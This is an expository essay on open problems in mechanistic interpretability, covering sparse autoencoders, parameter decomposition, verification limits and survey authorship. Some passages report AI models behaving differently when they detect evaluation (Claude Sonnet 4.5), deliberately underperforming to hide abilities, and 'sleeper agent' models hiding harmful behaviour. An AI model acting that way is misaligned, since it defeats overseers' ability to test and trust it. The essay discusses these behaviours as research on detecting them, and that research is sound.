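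Other ideas test the research programme itself. Lucius Bushnaq proposed writing ordinary code for every mechanism researchers can find in a very small language model, then comparing the code's performance with the model's. Lee Sharkey proposed explaining only what a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, does with the first word of a text. He argued that if researchers fail in such a simple case, they have little hope in harder ones. His proposal comes closer than Nanda's grades to testing whether the approach can work. But failure would be more informative than success, since a method that works on one word may still be useless for a long document.

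### Goals that depend on superposition

Chris Olah, who led much of the early research on circuits, ordered the field's goals by which must be achieved first. *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) describes what he and his colleagues hoped to do after solving superposition. They wanted to understand features and circuits reliably enough to check any larger claim about a network against them.

Olah gives an example of how easily a researcher who starts from a plausible idea can find false support for it. An image model has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes one layer before it has a detector for dogs' heads. A probe on the earlier layer can combine these detectors, leading the researcher to conclude wrongly that the layer already contains a dog detector.

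With this foundation, researchers could look for larger patterns. Features often come in families, such as neurons that each respond to a particular word in a particular language. A thousand words in twenty languages would make 20,000 features, but a researcher might need to understand only one pattern with two variables, word and language. Olah also hoped to find features that recur in many networks, and to explain how the formation of circuits produces a model's overall improvement during training.

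The final goal is to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers every possible input, whereas machine learning researchers usually measure average performance. If a model lies on one input in a million, a test on 1,000 random inputs will miss the fault 99.9 per cent of the time. With a complete set of features, researchers might be able to search for the causes of lying instead of waiting for a lie to appear. Olah thinks this might be possible if they can solve both superposition and the difficulty of scaling to large models, though he says the idea has "a significant chance of not working".

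Superposition comes first in this scheme because so much else depends on it, and it could still turn out to be the hardest problem. Bereska and Gavves don't rank the field's problems by difficulty either.

### Three groups and four axes

In their 2025 list, Sharkey and colleagues sort open problems into three groups. Methods and foundations problems concern the research itself, including how to decompose a network, how to use probes properly, and how much of the work AI could do. Application problems concern what the research is for, including monitoring, controlling and predicting AI systems, improving their training, and "microscope AI", which means extracting scientific knowledge that a network has learned and people lack. Socio-technical problems concern the field's place in society, including how explanations of AI decisions could support regulation and how researchers should judge their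 own success.

The three groups sort problems by who might work on them and why. They indicate little about difficulty, partly because the same obstacle can appear in all three. Poor methods for decomposing networks, for example, hold back basic research, make it hard to edit what a model knows, and leave regulators with few reliable tools.

The four axes of progress say more about difficulty. They are ways in which one goal can demand more understanding than another:

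- **Decomposition and description.** Some goals need a network split into its real parts, some need deep descriptions of the parts, and some need both.
- **Share of the network.** A single feature may be enough, or researchers may have to account for every part.
- **Range of inputs.** Researchers may need to understand the model on one narrow task or on everything it could meet.
- **Training.** Some goals require only an understanding of the finished model, while others require researchers to follow its mechanisms as they develop.

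A calculation shows why the share of the network matters. Suppose researchers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains a mechanism for deception, which could equally well be anywhere in it. They examine 30 per cent of the model's computations, with a method certain to find the mechanism if it is there, and find nothing. The probability that the model contains it is now

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 0.07.$$

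The search, with 30 per cent coverage, has lowered the risk from 10 to about 7 per cent. Barez and colleagues use a similar case with the same coverage to warn against concluding from a partial search that a model contains no such mechanism.

The range of inputs matters because averages can hide errors. If a simplified circuit overestimates the model's score by 20 points on half of the inputs and underestimates it by 20 on the rest, its average error is zero even though it is wrong on every input. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Joseph Miller and colleagues suggesting that this problem occurs in practice, since circuits that matched a model well on average matched it poorly on individual inputs.

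The table applies the axes to seven goals. The second column combines statements from different parts of the 2025 review, so its summaries are interpretations.

| Goal | Understanding needed | State in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Check a model's internals for signs of unsafe reasoning | Shallow descriptions of the parts involved in one kind of behaviour | "Likely feasible today" |
| Steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations | One direction that represents the concept | Moderate success with basic methods |
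| Notice when a model acts for abnormal reasons | Reliable decomposition into mechanisms, with few descriptions | Available methods found active latents, not active mechanisms |
| Edit one piece of knowledge without side effects | Good decomposition and good descriptions | Early techniques had flaws |
| Show that a model lacks a dangerous ability | All the parts, with at least basic descriptions | Perhaps within reach for specific abilities |
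| Predict which abilities will appear in training | How mechanisms change over time | Early evidence, some of it from artificial data |
| Prove that a model will behave as required | Enough for a mathematical proof covering a whole range of inputs | Toy models only |

### What is feasible and what is far off

The first and last rows of the table are the extremes. The first is white-box evaluation, in which researchers look inside the model instead of judging it only by its answers. This can help when a model behaves well only because it is being tested, or deliberately does badly to hide an ability.

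Sharkey and colleagues consider white-box evaluation feasible because a crude detector can still be useful. Suppose a model deceives the user in 10 of 1,000 conversations and merely discusses deception in another 90. A detector that can't tell the two apart flags all 100. Ninety of those flags are false alarms, but a person can now find all ten deceptions by reading 100 conversations instead of 1,000. The detector would miss a deception that uses none of the features it monitors, and Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to confirm that the learned features capture every worrying pattern.

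Later work supports their judgement. Barez and colleagues describe a study of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of an evaluation. Researchers found a vector that suppressed this awareness and used it to examine how the model behaved without that awareness, which did not require explaining the whole mechanism.

Formal verification, the last row, means proving that a system has a certain property on every input in a given range. Jason Gross and colleagues managed this for the accuracy of a transformer with a single layer, whose task was to pick the largest number in a short list. If the list has four numbers and each can take 64 values, there are

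$$64^4 \approx 16.8 \text{ million}$$

possible inputs, and a computer could simply check them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about $10^{470}$ different texts of 100 tokens, so nobody could check them one by one. A proof has to treat huge numbers of inputs together, and for that the researcher needs to know what the network does in the same way for all of them. Interpretability could supply that knowledge, but even the small case took great difficulty.

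Eric Michaud and colleagues converted simple trained networks into readable programs, which are easier to verify. Nobody knows how much of a large network's computation could be converted into clean code, or how long the code would be. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that verifying important properties of large, general AI systems is currently well beyond what mechanistic interpretability can do, and they leave open whether the methods could ever scale that far.

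### The RLHF test applied to interpretability

Sharkey and colleagues don't use the 2023 RLHF survey's labels, but a reader can still apply the survey's test to the problems that sound most like fundamental limits. The test is whether a solution would require a method that is no longer mechanistic interpretability.

The clearest candidate for a fundamental problem concerns the positions of features relative to one another. Researchers have found that some networks arrange the months in a circle. If neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart, a network could find the month four months after October by turning 120 degrees to February. A list of twelve separate month features leaves out the circle, and so doesn't show how the network does the calculation. Sharkey and colleagues write that if researchers have to understand how all features relate to all others, this "might pose a fundamental problem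 for current approaches to mechanistic interpretability". The largest dictionary they mention has 16 million latents, which form about 128 trillion pairs. If only relations between nearby features matter, and each feature has ten neighbours, there are at most 160 million relations to study.

The claim holds only if the overall arrangement of features matters, which nobody has established, and it applies only to current approaches. A new method that mapped this arrangement would still study a network's internal mechanisms, so the problem would not be fundamental to the field by the 2023 test.

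Proofs that don't yet scale might also be improved within mechanistic interpretability, by finding shorter proofs or training networks that are easier to analyse. The same may be true of editing knowledge. Sharkey and colleagues suspect that pieces of knowledge may belong to large, overlapping mechanisms, which would make it hard to remove one and leave the rest. But developers could train networks to keep certain knowledge in a separate region. They could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is a remedy outside interpretability, but the test is whether the problem requires an outside remedy, and this one may not.

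Solving a problem on the interpretability list almost never means leaving the field, because Sharkey and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability broadly. Their definition covers any work on the mechanisms by which networks generalise, that is, solve whole classes of problems. They even include training more easily decomposed networks among their open problems, although they describe building interpretable systems from the start as a separate tradition. Replacing sparse autoencoders with something better would still be mechanistic interpretability, whereas Casper and colleagues define RLHF by its three ingredients, so replacing one means leaving the method.

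Some answers change under Bereska and Gavves's narrower, bottom-up definition of the field. If probes for human concepts were the only way to detect deception, Bereska and Gavves would count them as a solution from outside the field, while Sharkey and colleagues would count them as one from inside. But even the narrower definition allows any number of new bottom-up methods.

On either definition, a few problems do require more than interpretability research. To prove that an AI agent is safe, researchers need a formal description of the world it acts in as well as knowledge of the agent, and Sharkey and colleagues note that such a description may be impossible. They also cite Andrew Smart and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's argument that an interpretation can depend on the setting in which people build or use the model. Whether a feature represents fairness, for instance, depends on which definition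 of fairness is appropriate, and analyzing the network can't settle that.

The test can also miss a real limit. Barez and colleagues point out that several explanations of a network may fit all the evidence, however thorough the experiments. For example, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the algorithm that small networks learn when trained on group operations (rules for combining elements, such as rotations). Dashiell Stander and colleagues later judged it incomplete and offered another. A third group found both incomplete and proposed a broader account that covered them. An explanation tested on finitely many inputs has the same weakness as a reward model trained on finitely many examples. But replacing mechanistic interpretability with behavioural tests would not remove this weakness, because their conclusions also rest on finite evidence.

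The test is more informative when researchers apply it to one method at a time. A sparse autoencoder describes a network as an unordered collection of features, and researchers may have to give up that description if the overall arrangement of features turns out to matter.

### Lists since 2025

Later lists sort problems differently, but those covered here have not adopted the tractable and fundamental labels. *MATS Applications Research Directions I'm Currently Excited*, written for applicants to a mentoring programme, is organised by areas that excite its author. It begins with a topic that Nanda's 2022 list could not have included, "thinking" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

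*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead names a shortage of human labour as the most pressing challenge. Large models have far too many features for people to study by hand, so the book recommends using language models to propose and test explanations. If labour is the main obstacle, the problem would be tractable in the 2023 survey's sense, because AI systems could do the work without changing the method. Sharkey and colleagues, however, expect that even fully automating the methods available in 2025 would not produce satisfactory explanations. Olah also worried that people who rely on one AI system to audit another would need a reason to trust the auditor.

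Barez and colleagues organise their open problems around conceptual questions, including when mechanistic understanding is necessary, whether an interpretation is true, and whether findings apply to networks other than transformers. They use the word "fundamental" for the technical challenges of tracing behaviour back to training data, such as approximation errors and memory requirements. They say these challenges motivate further research, so "fundamental" seems to mean serious rather than insoluble.

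They also describe six research orientations, which differ in what they aim for:

| Orientation | Aim |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make progress on tasks likely to help with safety, by any method |
| Ambitious | Understand completely how a model works |
| Developmental | Explain how a model's structure forms during training |
| Across time | Predict unwanted behaviour and prevent it during training |
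| Introspective | Have models explain themselves |
| Automated | Use AI to discover and check explanations on a large scale |

The seriousness of a problem therefore depends on the researcher's aim. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 study left much of the mechanism unexplained, which would be a shortcoming for an ambitious researcher but not for a pragmatic one. Pragmatic researchers may also use methods that ignore a model's internals, such as changing the prompt, and it matters little to them whether a solution still counts as mechanistic interpretability.

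Two of the orientations continue the axis that Sharkey and colleagues reserved for training, and progress on them has been limited. Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient, which measures how many nearby settings of a network's parameters perform almost equally well. The coefficient changes when new structures form in transformers. But researchers have matched the two only after training, and Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict such a change. Forecasts based on behaviour have gone further. Charlie Snell and colleagues finetuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

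Barez and colleagues ask when making a system safe requires mechanistic interpretability. This reverses the 2023 test, which asked whether a problem forces researchers to leave a method. In one case they cite, looking inside the models clearly helped. Researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models that hide harmful behaviour from ordinary tests, and a later study detected the behaviour from the models' activations. But in another experiment they cite, AI agents that audited models gained no clear advantage from current mechanistic tools over testing behaviour alone. Barez and colleagues also suggest that better safety training may eventually prevent many of the faults that now call for looking inside a model.

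## How the 2025 interpretability review treats sparse autoencoders

In January 2025, most researchers who wanted to split a language model into meaningful parts used sparse autoencoders, although it was not yet clear from the evidence whether they were better than rival methods. Sharkey and colleagues, several of whom had built sparse autoencoders themselves, list eight limitations of the method in their review. Some of them were also backing a rival method, which Lee Sharkey, the review's first author, and four colleagues at Apollo Research published the same month. They designed it to fill a gap that one of the eight limitations describes.

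### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one place in a network, a vector $h$, and rebuilds them from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has a direction in activation space. An encoder works out how active each latent is, and a decoder adds up the latents' directions in those amounts:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

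The list $f$ holds the activity of every latent, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions. In the standard form, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to improve, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total activity of the latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight.

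Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three latents, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. The first direction points along the first axis. Let the activations be (2, 0), let $\lambda$ be 0.2, and let the encoder use the same three directions with a bias of −0.1. Before the ReLU, the encoder's values are 1.9, −1.1 and −1.1, so only the first latent is active. The decoder returns (1.9, 0). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.38, so the loss is 0.39.

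The same vector has many other descriptions. The three directions add up to zero, so activities of 3, 1 and 1 also rebuild (2, 0) exactly, but the penalty is then 1.0. Without the penalty, the loss would not favour the simpler description. The penalty also makes training settle on an activity of 1.9, slightly below the true value of 2, because an activity of exactly 2 would remove the error but give a higher loss of 0.40. Some later versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the largest few activities.

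Sharkey and colleagues use the term sparse dictionary learning for sparse autoencoders and two similar methods, transcoders and crosscoders. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but predicts the next layer's activations instead of rebuilding its own input. A crosscoder can read from several layers and predict several at once.

### The eight limitations

Sharkey and colleagues call the limitations "practical and conceptual" but don't say which are which, so the sorting in this table is an interpretation.

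| Limitation | Kind of problem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction errors are too high | Mostly engineering | Larger dictionaries reduce the errors, though the errors have a structure that the method may be unable to capture |
| Large models are expensive to analyse | Engineering | The dictionaries are bigger than the layers they describe |
| The method assumes that networks represent concepts linearly | Assumption | The decoder can only add up directions |
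| Sparsity is a poor stand-in for interpretability | Assumption | Training can make the latents sparser without making them clearer |
| The arrangement of features goes unexplained | Assumption | The dictionary is an unordered collection |
| Some architectures are hard to analyse | Mostly engineering | Features may be spread across attention heads or layers |
| The method decomposes activations rather than mechanisms | Assumption | The weights do the computing |
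| The latents may lack the concept that a user needs | Unclear | The cause may be the dictionary, its training data or the model itself |

To measure reconstruction error, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model and check how much worse it performs. With a sparse autoencoder of 16 million latents inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent of its compute. In GPT-2 Small, rebuilt activations lowered performance by 10 per cent when the autoencoder was trained on data for the task under study, and by 40 per cent when it was trained on the full range of text.

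A model improves more slowly as training goes on, so the GPT-4 figure does not mean that the model lost nine tenths of its ability. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a much smaller model had a loss of about 2.97 at a tenth of its training compute and 2.71 after full training, a drop of less than a tenth. Even so, what is lost may include the subtle abilities that a model learns late, which an investigator would particularly want to explain.

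Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, but in the extreme case a dictionary has one latent for every input and reconstructs the activations perfectly without explaining them. Researchers can also include the remaining error as a separate term in their account, but this doesn't explain what the latents missed. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could predict much of an error's direction and size from the original activations, so the errors aren't just random noise. Some of the error may therefore come from structure that the method is badly suited to represent, which better engineering would not fix.

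The second limitation is the amount of computation required, which parameter counts illustrate. In a transformer whose layers pass on vectors of 768 numbers, a typical block of 3,072 neurons has about 4.7 million weights. A modest dictionary of 16,384 latents for the same vectors has about 25 million, roughly five times as many. Nobody had publicly tried to apply the method to every set of activations in a model, so the total computation required was unknown.

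The third limitation is that a sparse autoencoder's decoder can only describe what fits the linear representation hypothesis, because it has the same form. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each high-level concept as a direction in activation space and a combination of concepts as the sum of their directions. A concept's strength is how far the activations extend along its direction. The weak version of the hypothesis covers some concepts. The strong version covers all of them, and researchers have shown that it is false for some models. They have also refuted an older claim that every feature needs only one dimension, since a network that arranges the months in a circle needs at least two.

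Sharkey and colleagues support the weak version by noting that linear probes work, that adding vectors can steer models, and that sparse autoencoders find latents that look interpretable. The autoencoder evidence is the weakest, because an autoencoder returns directions whether or not the network represents concepts as directions, and people can find plausible meanings for arbitrarily chosen directions.

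The fourth limitation is that optimising for sparsity can favour latents that combine concepts the model handles separately. Suppose a model represents "red" and "triangle" along perpendicular directions, and its training data often mentions red triangles. Representing a red triangle with two separate latents, each with an activity of 1, takes a total activity of 2. One latent pointing midway between them can reconstruct the same vector with an activity of 1.41. If red triangles are common enough, the loss is lower with a "red triangle" latent.

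Sharkey and colleagues mention two related faults. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several narrow ones. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. They add that researchers dispute whether splitting is a problem.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents are basic units by training a second autoencoder to break them down further. It split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that researchers should either look for basic units by other means or choose a dictionary size that suits the task. Joseph Bloom, Neel Nanda and Sharkey co-wrote both that paper and the review, so some of the method's own users doubted that it finds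 a network's true parts.

The eighth limitation, and the most practical, is that an autoencoder may lack a good latent for the concept a user is looking for. The training data can be the reason. Autoencoders trained on general text usually had no good latent for refusing a harmful request, whereas those trained on chat transcripts did. The dictionary might also be too small, or the model might not use the concept in the way people do, in which case the autoencoder is working correctly and the user is looking for something the model doesn't contain.

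### Activations and mechanisms

The seventh limitation is that sparse autoencoders describe the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves. An autoencoder might show that a "France" latent is active in an early layer and a "Paris" latent in a later one, but not how the weights between them produced the second from the first. A researcher can investigate the connection afterwards, but this can take a lot of work or resources, and the result can depend on the chosen examples. Sharkey and colleagues make the same criticism of most of mechanistic interpretability, citing a 2025 piece by Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, who also co-wrote the review.

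A transcoder answers part of the criticism because it connects a layer's inputs to its outputs, but it does so with a substitute for the layer. Suppose part of a network squares its input, and the input is 0 or 1 in every example the researchers use. A substitute that copies its input will match the network every time, but given an input of 3, it will produce 3 instead of 9. Bushnaq and colleagues object to transcoders for this kind of reason. The substitute has a different mathematical form from the network, so it is a poor guide to how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs, or to which weights someone should edit.

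The criticism is correct, but the problem it describes is serious only for people who want to reverse engineer the network. Someone monitoring a model for signs of deception needs an activation that reliably accompanies deception and may not care how the weights produce that activation, but someone who wants to remove the deception by editing the weights does need to know.

### Parameter decomposition

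The rival method splits the weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Three of its five authors (Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim and Sharkey) also co-wrote the review, and the paper refers readers to the review for the faults of sparse dictionary learning.

The method treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and writes it as a sum of components:

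$$\theta = \sum_{c} P_c.$$

Many sets of components have the right sum, so training favors a set in which each component is simple and each input needs as few components as possible. For every batch of inputs, the method estimates how much each component contributed to the output and runs the network with only the top few. It then adjusts the components so that this reduced network produces the same output as the original, with a penalty on complicated components.

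In the toy model of superposition with five features and two hidden dimensions, for example, the weight matrix $W$ has five columns, one per feature. When only the third feature is active, the network uses only the third column, and setting the other four to zero would have little effect. The natural components are therefore five matrices, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, could return at most two components, because the model has only two hidden dimensions.

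Braun and colleagues recovered these components almost exactly. They also tested a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and found a component for each function. When they spread the neurons over two layers, more of the components mixed two functions. Training was brittle in the smallest model, and they acknowledged that applying the method to realistic networks remained unsolved.

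The most obvious obstacle was the computing resources required, since every component was as large as the whole network. In June, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called the first version impractical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* and replaced it with a method that splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each formed by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns contains about 2.4 million numbers, while a rank-one piece of the same shape needs only 3,840.

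The newer method also replaces the estimate of each component's contribution with a direct test. A small network predicts each component's causal importance $g$ for a given input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the component by a random number between $g$ and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A component with $g = 0$ can therefore shrink by any amount or vanish, while one with $g = 1$ stays unchanged. A penalty pushes $g$ towards zero, so a component should keep a high value only if the output depends on it.

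The table compares the two versions on the toy model. Direction measures how closely the recovered columns point the same way as the true ones, and size compares their lengths. A perfect result is 1 in every column.

| Toy model | Direction, first version | Size, first version | Direction, second version | Size, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
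| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

The second version also passed a test for feature splitting. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey inserted a layer that passes on a two-dimensional vector unchanged. A transcoder could describe this layer with ever more latents, each covering a narrower set of inputs. Parameter decomposition can't benefit from such splitting, because its pieces have to add up to the layer's actual weights. The second version correctly found two pieces for the layer, while the first version failed the test.

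They also withdrew part of an earlier success. In the network with 50 neurons, the first version had split the output weights into about 100 components, one for each function. They now believed those weights formed a single large component, and attributed the earlier result to a badly chosen setting. Braun and colleagues had counted this network among three in which their method found the true mechanisms. So even in toy models, the researchers' expectations partly determined which mechanisms they counted as "true", and the evidence for the rival method in January 2025 was weaker than it looked.

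*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models (2025)* gives a reason to keep trying, which is that methods based on activations provide no standard way to divide a model into a small set of reusable mechanisms. The paper also describes a third approach, which looks for components in weight space by reconstructing gradients (how a measure of the output changes as each weight changes) instead of the weights themselves.

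### Tests against simpler methods

Two sets of results soon after the preprint tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used them to build probes for particular concepts. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should learn well even from scarce or faulty data, because it has fewer irrelevant patterns to fit.

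Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They used activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each task they picked the autoencoder latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a probe on those. For comparison, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the original activations.

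They then simulated a researcher who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data and uses it on new data. They tested whether adding the autoencoder probes to the available methods would improve the final result.

| Condition | What varied | Effect of autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with slightly worse results overall |
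| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Direct comparison: no gain over logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Eight tasks with, for example, another language or altered names | Direct comparison: often worse than logistic regression |

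Adding an option can make the results worse because a method sometimes scores best on the validation data by luck. In the harder conditions, the researcher chose autoencoder probes for as many as 40 tasks, so the probes had many chances to help.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, with a test in another language. The most relevant of the eight selected latents responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the probe's score by 0.024, where the score is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The readable labels helped the researchers find a fault, but the repaired probe only partly solved the problem.

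Kantamneni and Engels (2025), who had wanted the method to succeed, write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until they found a strong baseline, and then the improvement disappeared. Their results also affect the eighth limitation, where Sharkey and colleagues cite earlier work by the same group as an example of the method's usefulness. In that work, a single latent classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical more accurately than a dataset's official labels. The 2025 study found that simple methods without autoencoders could detect poor-quality data about as well.

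Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion on a safety task. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (26 March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on kinds of jailbreak absent from training. Ordinary linear probes, which use all the activations, performed almost perfectly, while probes based on sparse autoencoders did worse. Because of this and parallel work, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment".

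This result is more convincing because the team had put so much work into the method. It had developed improved autoencoders and released a large collection of them for Gemma models, which Kantamneni and colleagues used. But the two studies are not independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-authored both. Both also set a task that suits ordinary probes, because the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Neither study measured whether autoencoders can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, although the possibility that they might is their main attraction. Kantamneni and colleagues also list a few earlier successes, each of which examined a single example. In one, Samuel Marks and colleagues used latents to find and remove bias from a classifier.

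### Attribution graphs

Anthropic continued to develop sparse dictionary learning. In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues there published a method for drawing attribution graphs, which show how a model's latents affect one another as it answers a given prompt. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The graph's nodes are the latents active on the prompt, and its arrows show their contributions to one another. If a latent has an activation of 2 and its connection to another has a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to the second latent.

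In the team's best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it activated latents for Texas on the way to answering Austin. When the researchers replaced these with latents for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than a readable label, because the researchers predicted what an intervention would do. However, they reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

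Attribution graphs reduce two of the eight limitations by handling features spread over several layers and connecting latents into a sequence of steps instead of leaving them as a list. They only partly address the criticism about mechanisms, because each graph describes one prompt, its connections belong to a substitute for the network, and the method does not explain why each attention head draws on particular earlier words. Bushnaq and colleagues credit transcoders with major advances in understanding what networks represent, but say that no method based on activations has yet been faithful enough to the underlying mechanisms.

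### The journal version and the rival

In September 2025 Sharkey and colleagues published the journal version of their review. They kept the eight limitations, with the same figures for GPT-4 and GPT-2 Small, and cited Ameisen and colleagues for progress on features that span layers. They also strengthened one phrase to say that latents depend "heavily" on the data used to train them.

The journal version differs from the January preprint mainly in its discussion of what might replace the method. The preprint suggests that better methods might take account of how features are arranged or how they develop during training, but it does not name parameter decomposition in its pages on decomposition. The journal version adds a sentence urging researchers to explore "very different approaches that show promise" and that avoid many of the problems of sparse dictionary learning. Its first example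 is decomposing or analysing a network's parameters, citing Braun and colleagues, and its other is deep Taylor decomposition, which describes the functions that a network computes locally.

One sentence with two examples is too little to call a campaign. The criticisms of sparse autoencoders had support well beyond Apollo Research, and by September DeepMind's team had acted on its own doubts. The 29 authors included two people from Anthropic, where work on the method continued. They also stated that Apollo Research had compiled their various views, and that individual authors might not share all of them.

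But the journal version treats the two methods unevenly. Sharkey and colleagues spend several pages on the faults of sparse autoencoders but do not mention those of the alternative, which some of them had already described in print. Braun and colleagues had found that the alternative method produced components that were too small, and they compared this to the same fault in sparse autoencoders. In June, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey called the cited method impractical, three months before the journal version recommended work of that kind. The new sentence also does not cite their improved version. The text may have been finished before June, but its authors already knew in January that the method worked only on toy models.

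The seventh limitation also favours parameter decomposition, though less explicitly. Sharkey and colleagues write that a network's parameters, together with its other parts, implement its mechanisms. If so, anyone looking for mechanisms has a good reason to decompose parameters. But a large network may not have separate mechanisms to find. Braun and colleagues add "if such mechanisms exist" when they state their aim, and the same qualification would have been useful in the review.

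On balance, the preprint allows for the rival method and the journal version mildly recommends it, but neither presents it as the answer. The journal version was slower to include negative findings about sparse autoencoders than its authors' interest in the rival might suggest. The eight limitations it lists do not mention the negative results of February and March, and the eighth still includes the grammar latent example.

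### Parameter decomposition in a language model

In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues, a group of eight of whom four are now at the interpretability company Goodfire, first applied the rival method to a complete language model. The model was small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert words to vectors and back, into rank-one pieces, and ended with about 10,000 in use. The model needed an average of 205 pieces at each position in a text.

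The new method changes the test of causal importance because random shrinking can miss pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both may look unnecessary. Multiplying each piece by its own random number between 0 and 1 moves the output by only about 1.7 on average. An adversary that searches for the most damaging combination keeps one piece and removes the other, which moves the output by 5. The method trains against such an adversary, so it should count both as important.

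Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. Some spanned several attention heads, which is hard to describe with sparse autoencoders. The researchers traced how pieces interacted when the model chose a pronoun or closed a bracket. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, which is direct evidence that a description of the weights can guide an edit.

The evidence on accuracy is less clear. With all its pieces, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Shrinking the unimportant pieces by random amounts raised the loss to that of a model trained with 27 per cent of the compute. Keeping only the important pieces lowered that figure to between 8 and 12 per cent. This last test is the closest to the one on GPT-4, where the dictionary rebuilt activations from active latents alone and the figure was 10 per cent. Parameter decomposition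 has the advantage of replacing nearly the whole model rather than one layer, but the comparison is rough because GPT-4 is much larger.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared parameter decomposition with transcoders on the same small model. For a given number of active parts, parameter decomposition lost less accuracy under all three ways of counting the parts. However, they had trained it to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's activations. When they trained both methods on the same objective, the advantage disappeared. The transcoders did worse only when the test differed from their training objective.

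The pieces also have faults. Some took part in two unrelated computations, the same problem that led researchers to stop using single neurons as units of analysis. The decomposition also withstood only a weak adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output moved from the original model's using KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree. The divergence was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They argue that complete resistance would not be desirable, but these figures leave it unclear how far anyone can trust the label "unimportant".

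The method also has the old problem of scale. *Weights Read and Write Features (2026)* reports that it gives uninterpretable pieces and poor edits on larger models. That finding needs independent confirmation because the paper proposes a competing form of parameter decomposition, which its subtitle describes as "grounded in activation space".

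## How the two surveys report disagreement

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has some co-authors who were improving sparse autoencoders and others who were building a rival to them. A survey with such a mix can either describe where its co-authors disagree or use wording that all of them accept. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) could also have taken either approach.

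### Authors, disclaimers and reviewers

The survey by Casper and colleagues lists its 32 authors under three roles. Stephen Casper and Xander Davies were the central writers and organisers, 25 people contributed to writing and planning, and five were advisors. The survey does not state who wrote which passage or whether everyone endorsed every label.

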